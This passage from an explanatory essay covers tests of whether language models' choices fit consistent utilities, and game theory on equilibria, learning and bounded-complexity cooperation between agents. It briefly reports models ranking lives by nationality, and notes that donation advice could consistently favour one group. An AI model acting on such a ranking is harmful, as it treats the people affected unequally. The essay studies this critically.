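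Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging creates consistency. When they pooled all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of whose separate sets had fitted a mixture. The pooled rankings agreed closely with one another, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, but they matched none of the separate sets. Chawla and colleagues checked each wording and order separately when they looked for violations, but their mixture model has no term for either. Some of the rankings it finds may therefore come from particular wordings or orders and have little to do with the language model switching between values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly warns that the results of such tests across the field vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the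 subject of the choice.

### Does reasoning make choices more consistent?

Wasson and colleagues' method required them to turn reasoning off, so their results may not generalize well to agents that reason at length before they act. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning on questions about von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Across model families and sizes, models complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned first.

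Tak and colleagues then examined one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. Given a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected payoff exceeded the sure sum. Unlike most people, it also weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities and gave losses about as much weight as gains. A risk-averse client would therefore need to tell such an agent to be more cautious.

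The same model strongly preferred a bet with known odds of 50% to one with unknown odds, although the prompt gave no reason to think the unknown odds were worse. A sentence in the prompt was also enough to change its attitude to risk. It refused almost every gamble when asked to simulate fear, and accepted gambles worth less than the sure sum when asked to simulate anger. Simulated emotion only modestly reduced its compliance with the axioms, so its choices were still fairly orderly, but they fitted a different utility function.

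Reasoning doesn't seem to remove position bias. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their thinking before choosing a portfolio. The bias grew in all four, and in one it also changed direction. Reasoning also made most of the models more decisive, so the raw figures exaggerate the change. Dividing the bias by the weight a model gives to utility shows roughly how much extra return would offset it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the favoured position was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and about 14 with it. For Gemma 2 9B, the figure rose from about 3 to about 8. Reasoning had no consistent effect on how cautious the models were, since the estimated β fell for two of them and rose for the other two.

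Several of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested also reasoned before answering, and they were still intransitive. One of them, DeepSeek-R1 14B, needed the most rankings of any model on the moral dilemmas. These results probably differ from Tak and colleagues' because a model can choose between a gamble and a sure sum by a calculation that gives the same result every time. No calculation settles which of two people a car should hit, so a model can produce a sensible argument for either answer and may produce a different one on the next attempt. The models in these tests are mostly small, though, and larger ones may well be more consistent.

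### Do fitted utilities motivate anything?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model's fitted utilities affect what it does when it isn't choosing between outcomes. They first ran an experiment like Mazeika and colleagues', having seven models choose between pairs of outcomes. Each outcome was either a policy or a statement that a certain number of animals, or people of a given religion or nationality, would be saved. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4% of the others on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

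The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promise. Zhou and Ackerman ran other comparisons in the same way to check that the judges could detect a difference when there was one.

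| First version of the prompt | Second version | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a highly ranked outcome | Promises a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Leaves this out | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The prospect of a highly ranked outcome didn't reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, while simply urging the model to try hard improved it in 25. Bigger differences in utility didn't help. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake, and the models did no better on essays when they could reason first.

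Urging the models to try harder improved their work, so they had not already been doing their best. This counts against one possible defence of the fitted utilities, that effort has no disutility for a model. On that defence, a maximiser would do its best for any outcome worth having, and its work should be equally good in both versions.

It is harder to rule out that the models gave the promise no credence. A model can choose between two outcomes without believing that either will happen, but trying harder on a competition entry makes sense only if the entry might really save 1,000 people. The models' writing does change when the sponsor promises a harmful outcome. But their developers have trained them to avoid helping harmful causes, and that training could lower the quality of the work whether or not the models find the promise credible. So the experiment shows that the fitted utilities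 don't work as incentives in prompts like these, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that has good reason to think its work will bring about the outcome.

Still, the result fits Castelfranchi's view that utility is a device for choosing rather than an additional motive. The fitted utilities summarise a model's choices very well, but a ranking that places one nationality's lives above another's is poor evidence that the model has a hidden plan to favour the higher-ranked nationality.

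However, when an agent's job is to choose, the ranking can do harm even if it does not motivate the agent. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model that recommends charities could favour the same nationality every time, even if it would not write better essays to save people of that nationality.

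## Why does perfect rationality not settle what interacting agents should do?

Suppose an agent's choices do fit a utility function, and it has all the computing power it needs. It can work out its best action if its results depend only on what it does and on chance. But if they also depend on a second agent of the same kind, it may be unable to, because each agent's best action depends on what the other will do.

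### Two places to meet

Two delivery robots have to meet so that one can hand the other a parcel, and they can't exchange messages. One has its dock beside the lobby, the other on the fifth floor. Each prefers to meet near its own dock but would rather travel than miss the other. The lobby robot's payoff comes first:

| | Upstairs robot goes to the lobby | Upstairs robot goes to the fifth floor |
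|---|---|---|
| Lobby robot goes to the lobby | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Lobby robot goes to the fifth floor | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both go to the lobby, neither gains by going elsewhere, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Meeting on the fifth floor is another. In a third, both robots randomise. If the upstairs robot goes to the lobby with probability q, the lobby robot expects 2q from the lobby and 1 − q from the fifth floor. It is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which makes q = 1/3. By the same reasoning, the lobby robot goes upstairs with probability 1/3. They then meet with probability

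(2/3)(1/3) + (1/3)(2/3) = 4/9,

and each expects a payoff of 2/3. Each would do better at the other's favourite place, where it would get 1.

The definition of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to prefer any of the three equilibria. The mixed equilibrium is the only one that treats the robots alike, and it is the worst for both. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem doesn't single one out either, because it assumes that each player already knows what the other expects.

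The problem arises even when the agents' interests don't conflict. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek) gives a game in which both players get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing b is still an equilibrium, since an agent that expects the other to choose b should choose b too. Most people would expect a sensible pair to choose a, but the principle "pick the equilibrium that is best for everyone" doesn't follow from maximising one's own utility. It also gives the two robots no guidance, because no equilibrium in their game is best for both.

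### What repetition adds

When the same robots meet every day, better outcomes become possible, but so do new bad ones. This follows from the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. A player's minmax payoff is the most it can get when the others do their best to keep its payoff low. The theorem states that if a game is repeated without a known end and the players are patient enough, every combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than its minmax payoff can be achieved in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

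In the proof, the players follow some pattern of moves under the threat that if one of them departs from it, the others will hold that player to its minmax payoff from then on. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a probability δ of another round. Two players who cooperate until someone defects, and defect ever after, each expect a total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 at once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2, though backward induction would rule it out if everyone knew which round was the last. But if δ is high enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both cooperate for two rounds and Row alone defects in every third. Row then averages 3.67 a round and Column averages 2.

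In the robots' game, the minmax payoff is 2/3 a day. The theorem allows the robots to alternate between meeting in the lobby and meeting on the fifth floor, which gives each of them 1.5 a day. It also allows a four-day cycle in which they meet in the lobby, miss each other, meet upstairs and miss each other again, which gives each of them 0.75 a day. A robot that broke this cycle to meet the other on a day when they would have missed each other would earn more that day. But the other would then switch permanently to the mixed strategy, and both would average 2/3 a day from then on.

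In the panel report by Binmore and colleagues, the economist Ken Binmore answered that history determines which equilibrium a society plays. The sociologist Émile Durkheim had argued that societies have properties that nobody could explain by examining their members. Binmore thought it better to treat such properties as conventions. The "Game of Life" that a society plays has many equilibria, and a convention gets everyone to play the same one. On his view, that equilibrium defines the society. He still saw a role for individual rationality, because defining an equilibrium requires it, and because only equilibria can last in a society whose members respond to incentives.

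This explains well why people in one country all drive on the same side of the road. It also implies that rationality only narrows the options and that something else must determine which one agents choose. Two robots from different manufacturers have no shared history when they first meet. Their designers could program them to use the lobby on odd days and the fifth floor on even ones, but that works only if both designers choose the same rule. Agents built on language models may have an advantage, since they can learn human conventions from their training text.

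### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

Even agents that would accept any equilibrium have to find one. This is easy when each agent has two actions, but it may not be when each has a thousand.

Nash proved that an equilibrium always exists, which makes the difficulty of finding one awkward to classify. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that the standard label for hard problems, NP-complete, applies to yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou therefore defined a class called PPAD, largely with Nash equilibrium in mind.

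Suppose every room in a building has at most one door in and one door out, all of them one-way, and you start in a room with only a door out. You can never enter the same room twice, so if you keep walking, you must eventually reach a room with no way out, which is the end of the line. But if the building has 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, and you have only a small program that works out which rooms adjoin the one you are in, walking there could take longer than the age of the universe. PPAD is the class of search problems that one can translate into finding the end of such a line. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

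Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium, even with a tiny error allowed, is PPAD-complete for games with four players. Others soon extended the result to three players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that it also holds for two, although many researchers had hoped that two-player games would be easier, as they are when one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), which they wrote with Shang-Hua Teng, gives the full account. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describe the main idea of the proof, which is to turn any building of the kind above into a game whose equilibria carry out, step by step, the computation that locates the end of a line. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore also find the end of any such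 line quickly.

The result still stands, and *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) builds on it to study games where every payoff is 0 or 1. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) bears on choosing between equilibria. The index is a sign, +1 or −1, that theorists can attach to each equilibrium of most games. In the robots' game, the two meeting places have index +1 and the wasteful mixed equilibrium has index −1. Finding an equilibrium of index +1 is complete for PPADS, a class that contains PPAD, so requiring index +1 doesn't make the search easier in general.

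PPAD-completeness is strong evidence that a problem is hard, but not proof. If P equalled NP, every problem in PPAD would have a fast method of solution. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* confirms that the P versus NP question was still open after the AI companies' announcements of autumn 2026.

A related result concerns approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than some fixed small amount by switching. A known method finds one in time that grows roughly as n^(log n) for n actions, which is much better than exponential but worse than any fixed power. The computer scientist Aviad Rubinstein showed that no method can do much better, assuming that finding the end of a line takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models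 had disproved a similar assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. That hypothesis is about how hard it is to satisfy logical formulas, and a fast enough method for doing so would also find the ends of lines. Rubinstein's bound may therefore need a different basis. PPAD-completeness doesn't rely on either assumption.

Agents that play repeatedly and adjust, instead of computing an equilibrium, may not reach one quickly. Rubinstein and the mathematician Yakov Babichenko proved that no method of adjusting to past play quickly reaches even an approximate equilibrium in every game, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* (2017). Faster computers wouldn't help, because the limit comes from how much information the players have to exchange when each starts out knowing only its own payoffs. Equilibrium is still easy to reach in many particular games. But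 anyone who assumes that players will reach it in a given game has to supply an argument for that, as the computer scientist Noam Nisan told Quanta.

### Predicting someone who is predicting you

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer explained how rational players with unlimited time and computing power might learn to play an equilibrium. Each player assigns probabilities to the strategies its opponent might be using, updates them as the game goes on, and always plays a best response. Their play will come as close as one likes to that of a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs contain what Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent really uses.

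Rational players can easily hold beliefs that rule out what the other is actually doing. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a biased coin with an unknown bias. After a few rounds, one side will look slightly more likely, and the best response is then to show the side that wins against it, with no randomizing. Both players are therefore choosing a side based on past rounds, which each had assumed the other would not do.

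Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that the problem is general. In matching pennies, a few extra lines of code can turn any program that doesn't randomise into an "evil twin" that works out which side the original will show and beats it. A player using the original loses every round against the twin, although it could have broken even by tossing a fair coin. If the original is a best response to the player's beliefs, the player must be practically certain that it won't meet the twin. But the twin is hardly more complicated than the original, so an open-minded player has no good reason to rule it out. A player that allows for all such twins needs a more complicated program, which its opponent may not have considered.

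Nachbar showed that the conflict arises for impatient players in every game where neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the others. In some games, including matching pennies and the robots' meeting game, it arises no matter how patient the players are. He claimed that caution and open-mindedness can't guarantee that learning succeeds, not that it must fail.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replied that many of these twins are implausible. If a robot always goes to the lobby, its evil twin always goes upstairs, so the twin also gets nothing every day. Players only need to be able to learn the strategies that a rational opponent might use. Norman found that this weaker requirement makes rational learning possible in many coordination games. Matching pennies remains a problem because the evil twin wins in that game. Norman's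 correction seems fair, and it suggests that prediction is hardest where agents most want to be unpredictable.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, reached a harsher conclusion without restricting the players' beliefs or learning rules. Their two players each show heads or tails to compete for prizes, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. If, after ten rounds, A expects B to show tails, A has a definite best response. If B predicts well, B will foresee that response and show heads, making A's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, but a strictly rational player randomises only when its two actions have exactly the same expected utility.

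The probability that B's tastes produce an exact tie is zero. B's prediction can depend only on its initial beliefs and the record of play, and ten rounds have just 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible records. B therefore has at most about a million possible predictions after ten rounds, while its liking for each prize can be any real number within some range. Extending this argument to players who plan ahead is much harder, but Foster and Young proved that in such games, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. An observer might not notice this failure, because with some learning rules the players' long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium even though the players themselves never play it.

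### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer's argument requires a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Small sets like this exist. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best response has the same form. But if we add tit for tat to the set, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set.

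*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a set that includes every strategy a computer could follow. Programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because each simulates the other simulating it. The construction replaces simulation with a reflective oracle, an idealised device introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A program can ask the oracle whether another program will output 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program also consults the oracle.

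A contradiction could arise if a program queries the oracle about which output the program is more likely to give, then gives the other one. The oracle avoids this by answering at random. If it gives each answer half the time, the program gives each output half the time, so neither output is more likely and neither answer is wrong. The oracle is allowed to randomise only in borderline cases like this, or when a program might never finish.

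*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the earlier paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and gives a solution. It also explains how the solution avoids the impossibility results. Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every randomising strategy in the set there is a similar one that doesn't randomise, which isn't true of this set. Foster and Young's theorem assumes that payoffs can be any real number, whereas Wyeth and colleagues consider only countably many games, and the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value. The restriction on payoffs is reasonable for artificial agents, because a computer has to represent their payoffs anyway. The oracle is a much bigger idealisation. A real program can approximate the oracle's answers, and the approximations eventually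 stop changing, but nobody can tell when they have.

These results assume that the players know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues showed that players who don't know this can keep making poor choices. In their version of matching pennies, one agent keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The second agent wins only a third of the time and could easily do better, but it doesn't change because it believes that any change would probably leave it with nothing forever. It never tests this belief, so it never learns that the belief is false. The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which an agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, favoring those that now seem more probable, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes agents explore enough to approach an equilibrium.

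But none of this determines which equilibrium they reach. Suppose each robot asks the oracle where the other will go. An oracle could consistently answer "lobby" to both or "fifth floor" to both. The robots will meet if they consult the same oracle, but whoever supplies the oracle has then chosen the place.

### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) used reflective oracles to describe agents that count themselves as part of the world they predict. A standard learning agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to each action. An embedded agent also predicts its own actions, so what it learns about itself can be evidence about others. For example, if two agents are copies of the same AI model, each can expect the other to behave as it does.

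This changes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent assigns probability q to the other agent making the same choice it does, whichever choice that is. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q and defecting has q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better if q is above 5/7. Two exact copies, with q = 1, will both cooperate.

Not everyone accepts this reasoning, which follows evidential decision theory in recommending the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about. One player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so causal decision theory recommends defecting, which pays more whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues make a good case that agents should use similarity to predict each other, but causal decision theorists reject the further step from prediction to choice. Meulemans and colleagues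 also prove that an agent which favours simple hypotheses will always see some link between its own behaviour and its surroundings, because a world of similar agents is simpler to describe. A weak link is not enough, however, since the agent cooperates only if q is above 5/7.

Similarity also helps the two robots only a little. Suppose they run the same program, which sends each to its own favourite place with probability x. Each robot's expected payoff is then 3x(1 − x), which reaches its maximum of 0.75 at x = 1/2. This is more than the 2/3 from the mixed equilibrium but less than the 1 that a robot gets by giving way. The copies would meet every time if the program included a rule such as "when in doubt, use the lobby", but such a rule is again a convention.

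### Settling for less than Nash equilibrium

Computer scientists often reply that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside source picks a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its own action, and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. For example, a cloud server could toss a coin to send both robots to the lobby or both to the fifth floor, so that they would meet every day and average 1.5 each.

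Correlated equilibria are also easy to compute from a table of payoffs. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the source picks a for the first player and b for the second. The first player has no reason to replace a with a′ if

Σ_b p(a, b) [u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

and the second player's conditions have the same form. The unknown probabilities are never multiplied together, so this is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so each p(a, b) is a product of two unknowns, and that is what makes the problem hard.

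Agents can even approach a weaker kind of equilibrium without a shared signal or any model of each other. An agent's external regret is how much more payoff it would have received by playing the best single action in every round, with the others' moves unchanged. An agent using the multiplicative weights method is more likely to choose actions that would have done better so far. Loftin and colleagues cite an upper bound of √((T/2) ln N) on this method's expected regret over T rounds, with N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 59 in total, or 0.006 per round. If all the agents have almost no regret per round, the record of their joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action.

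The guarantee covers only the average over the whole record, so the agents' strategies may never stop changing, and an agent may still be unable to predict the next round. It also doesn't ensure a good outcome. In Loftin and colleagues' game with payoffs of 2 and 1, two agents that always choose b have no regret. A correlated equilibrium doesn't determine how to divide the gains either, because a cloud service that sent the robots to the lobby nine days out of ten would also give neither a reason to disobey.

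Low regret can also rule out good outcomes. Regret is calculated as if the other player's moves would have stayed the same, but in a repeated game they might have changed. Whenever an agent cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 1 or 2 less than it would by defecting in that round. An agent that cooperates in half the rounds therefore has a regret of at least 0.5 per round. To bring its regret close to zero, it has to defect almost always, so two such agents get about 1 each and miss the cooperation that the folk theorem allows.

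Loftin and colleagues tried to combine the safety of low regret with the benefits of a convention. Their agent plays its part in a prearranged equilibrium and switches to a no-regret method if its losses grow too large. Two agents with the same convention do well together, and each keeps its regret low against a stranger. But if one robot expects to meet in the lobby and the other expects to meet upstairs, they have no guarantee of a good outcome. Loftin and colleagues hoped for a single agent that could learn to cooperate with any partner of this kind. But they point out that some partners might open with a secret sequence of moves and refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't know it, and that learning to cooperate with every low-regret partner is impossible in general.

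## Can limits on computation make cooperation possible?

The folk theorem shows that players can sustain cooperation in a game without a known end. Suppose instead that two players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, with the same payoffs as before (5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone). Each would earn 30 if both cooperated throughout, but perfectly rational players earn only 10 each.

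Backward induction leads both players to defect in all ten rounds. Nothing follows round ten, so it is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and both defect. In round nine, each knows that the other will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so cooperating can't earn any later cooperation and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Game theorists call this unravelling.

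No pair of plans that leads to some cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, whatever threats the plans include. A player who cooperates in the last round where anyone does could gain at least 1 point by defecting in that round instead. If it kept defecting afterwards, it would still earn at least the 1 point per round it was going to get anyway.

The people who cooperate in experiments end up with more than this, and it seems odd to call them irrational for doing better.

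### Players that can't count to ten

The game theorist Abraham Neyman offered an explanation in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His players still maximise utility and know the game fully, but the complexity of their strategies is limited.

He modelled each player as a finite automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state is the machine's only memory. It determines the machine's next move, and together with the other player's move it determines the next state. For example, a machine that cooperates until its partner defects, and then always defects, needs two states. It starts in "friendly", where it cooperates, and moves permanently to "punishing", where it defects, if its partner defects.

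Suppose your partner uses this machine for ten rounds. If you first defect in round k, you get 3 in each earlier round, 5 in round k and at most 1 in each later round, for a total of

3(k − 1) + 5 + (10 − k) = 2k + 12.

Your total score is 32 if you first defect in round ten, 30 if you first defect in round nine, and less if you defect earlier. Cooperating throughout also gives 30, so you gain only by waiting until round ten to defect.

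Your machine needs ten states to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Your partner cooperates every time, so your machine can't use its partner's moves to work out which round it is. If it were in the same state in two of the first nine rounds, it would loop through cooperative states and never defect. It therefore needs nine different states for cooperating and a tenth for defecting. If neither player can have more than nine states, neither can gain by abandoning the two-state machine, so cooperation throughout is an equilibrium.

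The outcome depends on the cap, here the same for both players:

| Most states allowed | Equilibria of the ten-round game |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only defection throughout |
| 2 to 9 | Cooperation throughout is one, defection throughout is another |
| 10 to 511 | None with cooperation throughout |
| 512 or more | Only defection throughout |

A machine with one state can't punish defection. With a cap of between two and nine states, cooperation throughout is possible but not guaranteed, because two machines that always defect are still in equilibrium. A machine with 512 states can use 511 of them to represent every sequence of moves its partner might have made before each of the first nine rounds, and the remaining one to defect permanently. It can then follow any plan and switch to permanent defection in any round, which is all that the argument against clever threats requires.

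The partner's strategy also matters. The lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* give the same limits, from 2 states up to one fewer than the number of rounds, for an equilibrium in which both players use tit for tat. This equilibrium holds if a lone defector gets 4, as in the game Yue and Mengrui use in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*. It fails if the payoff is 5, because a machine with five states can then defect in every fifth round and earn 12 + 5 + 0 + 9 + 5 = 31 against tit for tat over ten rounds, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout.

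### Longer games and larger machines

A cap just below the number of rounds is a rather delicate assumption, but Neyman's main result allows much larger machines. As Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, states it, for any whole number k there is a length T₀ such that, in every game of T ≥ T₀ rounds, if both players' caps lie between

T^(1/k) and T^k,

some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. For k = 3 and a thousand rounds, the range runs from 10 states to a billion, provided that a thousand rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply.

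In 1994 the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis raised the upper limit further. According to Golbeck's *Finite Automata to Represent Bounded Rationality* (2005), they proved that for any ε > 0 there is a constant c such that, if one of the two machines in an N-round prisoner's dilemma has at most 2^(cN) states, some equilibrium gives both players an average payoff within ε of the cooperative payoff. They proved a similar result for other games, with a cap on every player's number of states.

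These machines have more than enough states to count the rounds, so the equilibrium has to use up those states. Each player opens with a random string of moves, called its "business card" in the slides. The players then even out any difference in score that the cards caused. After that, they alternate between cooperating and playing a combination of the two cards to prove that they remember both. Any mistake leads to permanent defection. A machine needs a separate set of states for each card it might have received, so a card of 20 moves multiplies the machine's size by about a million. A machine close to its cap then has no states left for counting. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, describes Neyman's version as a "password to heaven".

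The exponential limit can't be raised much. Neyman shows that once every player's cap exceeds e^(cT), for some constant c that depends on the game, the equilibrium payoffs return to those of the ordinary game.

### When memory costs something

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) attaches a tiny penalty to every state a player's machine maintains, whereas a cap on the number of states penalizes none of the states within it. Players care first about their average payoff over an infinitely repeated game, and choose the smaller machine when two give the same average.

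If each state in a player's machine lowers that player's payoff, the usual cooperative equilibrium fails. When both players use the two-state machine that punishes defection, neither ever defects, so neither uses its punishing state, and each can do better by removing it. That leaves a machine that always cooperates, and the other player's best response is to defect every time. Rubinstein compares unused punishments to institutions and abilities that decay when nobody uses them.

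He also required each machine to remain optimal at every later stage of the game, so players discard any state they will no longer use. The only possible outcomes are then mutual defection or a cycle in which the players take turns defecting alone. With the payoffs used here, taking turns equally gives each player 2.5 a round, instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Each player cooperates when its turn comes because the other would otherwise keep defecting. This threat needs no extra state because defecting is already part of normal play.

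Full cooperation can return if players have to keep the machine they started with. Rubinstein describes an equilibrium, from his work with Dilip Abreu, in which both players defect in the first round and cooperate in every later one. Each machine starts to cooperate only after the other has defected, so it uses its punishing state at least once. The equilibrium also assumes that a lone defector gets 4. If a lone defector gets 5, a one-state machine that always defects alternates between 1 and 5 against this strategy. That averages 3, the same as cooperation, so the players would need a longer opening phase before cooperating.

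Simulated evolution supports the same conclusion. In *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information*, a population of automata often evolved from defection to cooperation. Cooperation broke down when the simulation penalised large machines, but not when it penalised machines for switching states frequently.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) generalises the idea of costly computation. Players choose programs, and a player's utility can depend on the programs' running time, memory use or length as well as on the moves they produce. A rational player can therefore decline to solve a problem. For example, a player might win $2 for correctly saying whether a huge number is prime, lose $1,000 for a wrong answer and get $1 for passing. Under classical theory, the player works out the answer however large the number is. In Halpern and Pass's framework, the player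 passes if the computation costs too much.

They obtain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length by charging α for any use of memory. The players also discount the future, so that a point in round m is worth only δ^m. Tit for tat counts as memoryless, because each program receives the other's last move as an input. Halpern and Pass use payoffs in which defecting alone in the last round gains 2 points, worth 2δ^N in a game of N rounds. To do it, a program has to keep track of the round. If N is above 2 and δ is between 0.5 and 1, tit for tat is therefore an equilibrium whenever

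α ≥ 2δ^N.

With δ = 0.95, a penalty of about 0.012 points is enough for a hundred rounds, but with ten rounds it would have to be about 1.2 points.

Penalising computation can also leave a game with no equilibrium. Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors for 1 point, and each loses 1 point for using a program that always makes the same move, or 2 points for using one that randomises. Whatever the other player does, some fixed move scores at least as well as randomising before the penalty, and its penalty is 1 point smaller, so neither player will randomise in equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, any player who isn't winning can do better by switching to the move that beats the other's. Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium depends on players being able to randomise without a penalty.

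The same problem can arise without a direct penalty for randomising. A program that tosses a fair coin T times has 2^T equally likely results, which can't be divided into three equal groups, so it can't choose each of three moves with equal probability. It could toss twice, assign one move to each of three results and start again on the fourth, but this could take any number of tosses. If extra time lowers a player's payoff at all, there is again no exact equilibrium, though the players can come very close to one. Halpern and Pass show that, under some technical conditions, equilibria do exist if randomising carries no penalty at all.

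They acknowledge that almost any behaviour is an equilibrium under a suitably chosen penalty for computation, a problem that resource-rational analysis shares. They suggest a test for the prisoner's dilemma in which players see a counter of the rounds remaining. If people defect more when they can see the counter, keeping count themselves probably took some effort.

### A small doubt about the other player

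Cooperation can also survive between players with unlimited computing power if one of them might not be fully rational. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) assume that Column believes there is a small probability δ that Row can only play tit for tat.

If a rational Row ever departs from tit for tat, its rationality becomes common knowledge, so backward induction applies and both players defect until the end. As long as Row plays tit for tat, Column can't tell whether Row is rational. Column can cooperate until Row defects, which risks about 1 point if Row is rational and gains 2 points a round if Row is a tit-for-tat player. If n rounds are left and δ is the probability that Row is a tit-for-tat player, the expected payoff from this strategy is at least 2δn − 1 points higher than from mutual defection. At δ = 1%, that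 difference is positive once more than 50 rounds remain. A rational Row therefore has a reason to keep imitating tit for tat, because Column's cooperation over many rounds is worth more to it than a single gain from defecting.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has a limit that depends on δ but not on the length of the game. If we leave aside equilibria that another equilibrium improves on, their formula implies, for the payoffs used here, that nobody defects while more than

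3 + 6/δ

rounds remain. With a 1% doubt this is 603 rounds, so in a game of 10,000 the players cooperate in at least the first 9,397. In a game of ten it guarantees nothing unless δ is above 6/7. The bound is loose, as Kreps and colleagues point out. Even if Column were certain that Row played tit for tat, the formula would allow defection in the last nine rounds, although Column would want to defect only in the last.

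Cooperation can be rational even when Column knows that Row is rational, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row will still imitate tit for tat in the hope of fooling Column, and Column will pretend to be fooled because that brings a higher payoff. The argument also works with further layers of uncertainty about who knows what, so cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as Row's rationality is not common knowledge.

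The kind of doubt players have about each other matters. If each player thinks the other might simply enjoy mutual cooperation, cooperating until the last few rounds is one equilibrium, but others have no long-run cooperation. If only one player has such a doubt, both defect throughout. A different kind of doubt can help select between equilibria. In *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, Aumann and Sorin (1989) study repeated games in which one outcome is best for everyone, such as the game with payoffs of 2 and 1 in the previous section. If each player thinks the other might be following a fixed strategy with a short memory, every equilibrium in which nobody randomises gives payoffs close to the best.

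### Do the limits apply to real programs?

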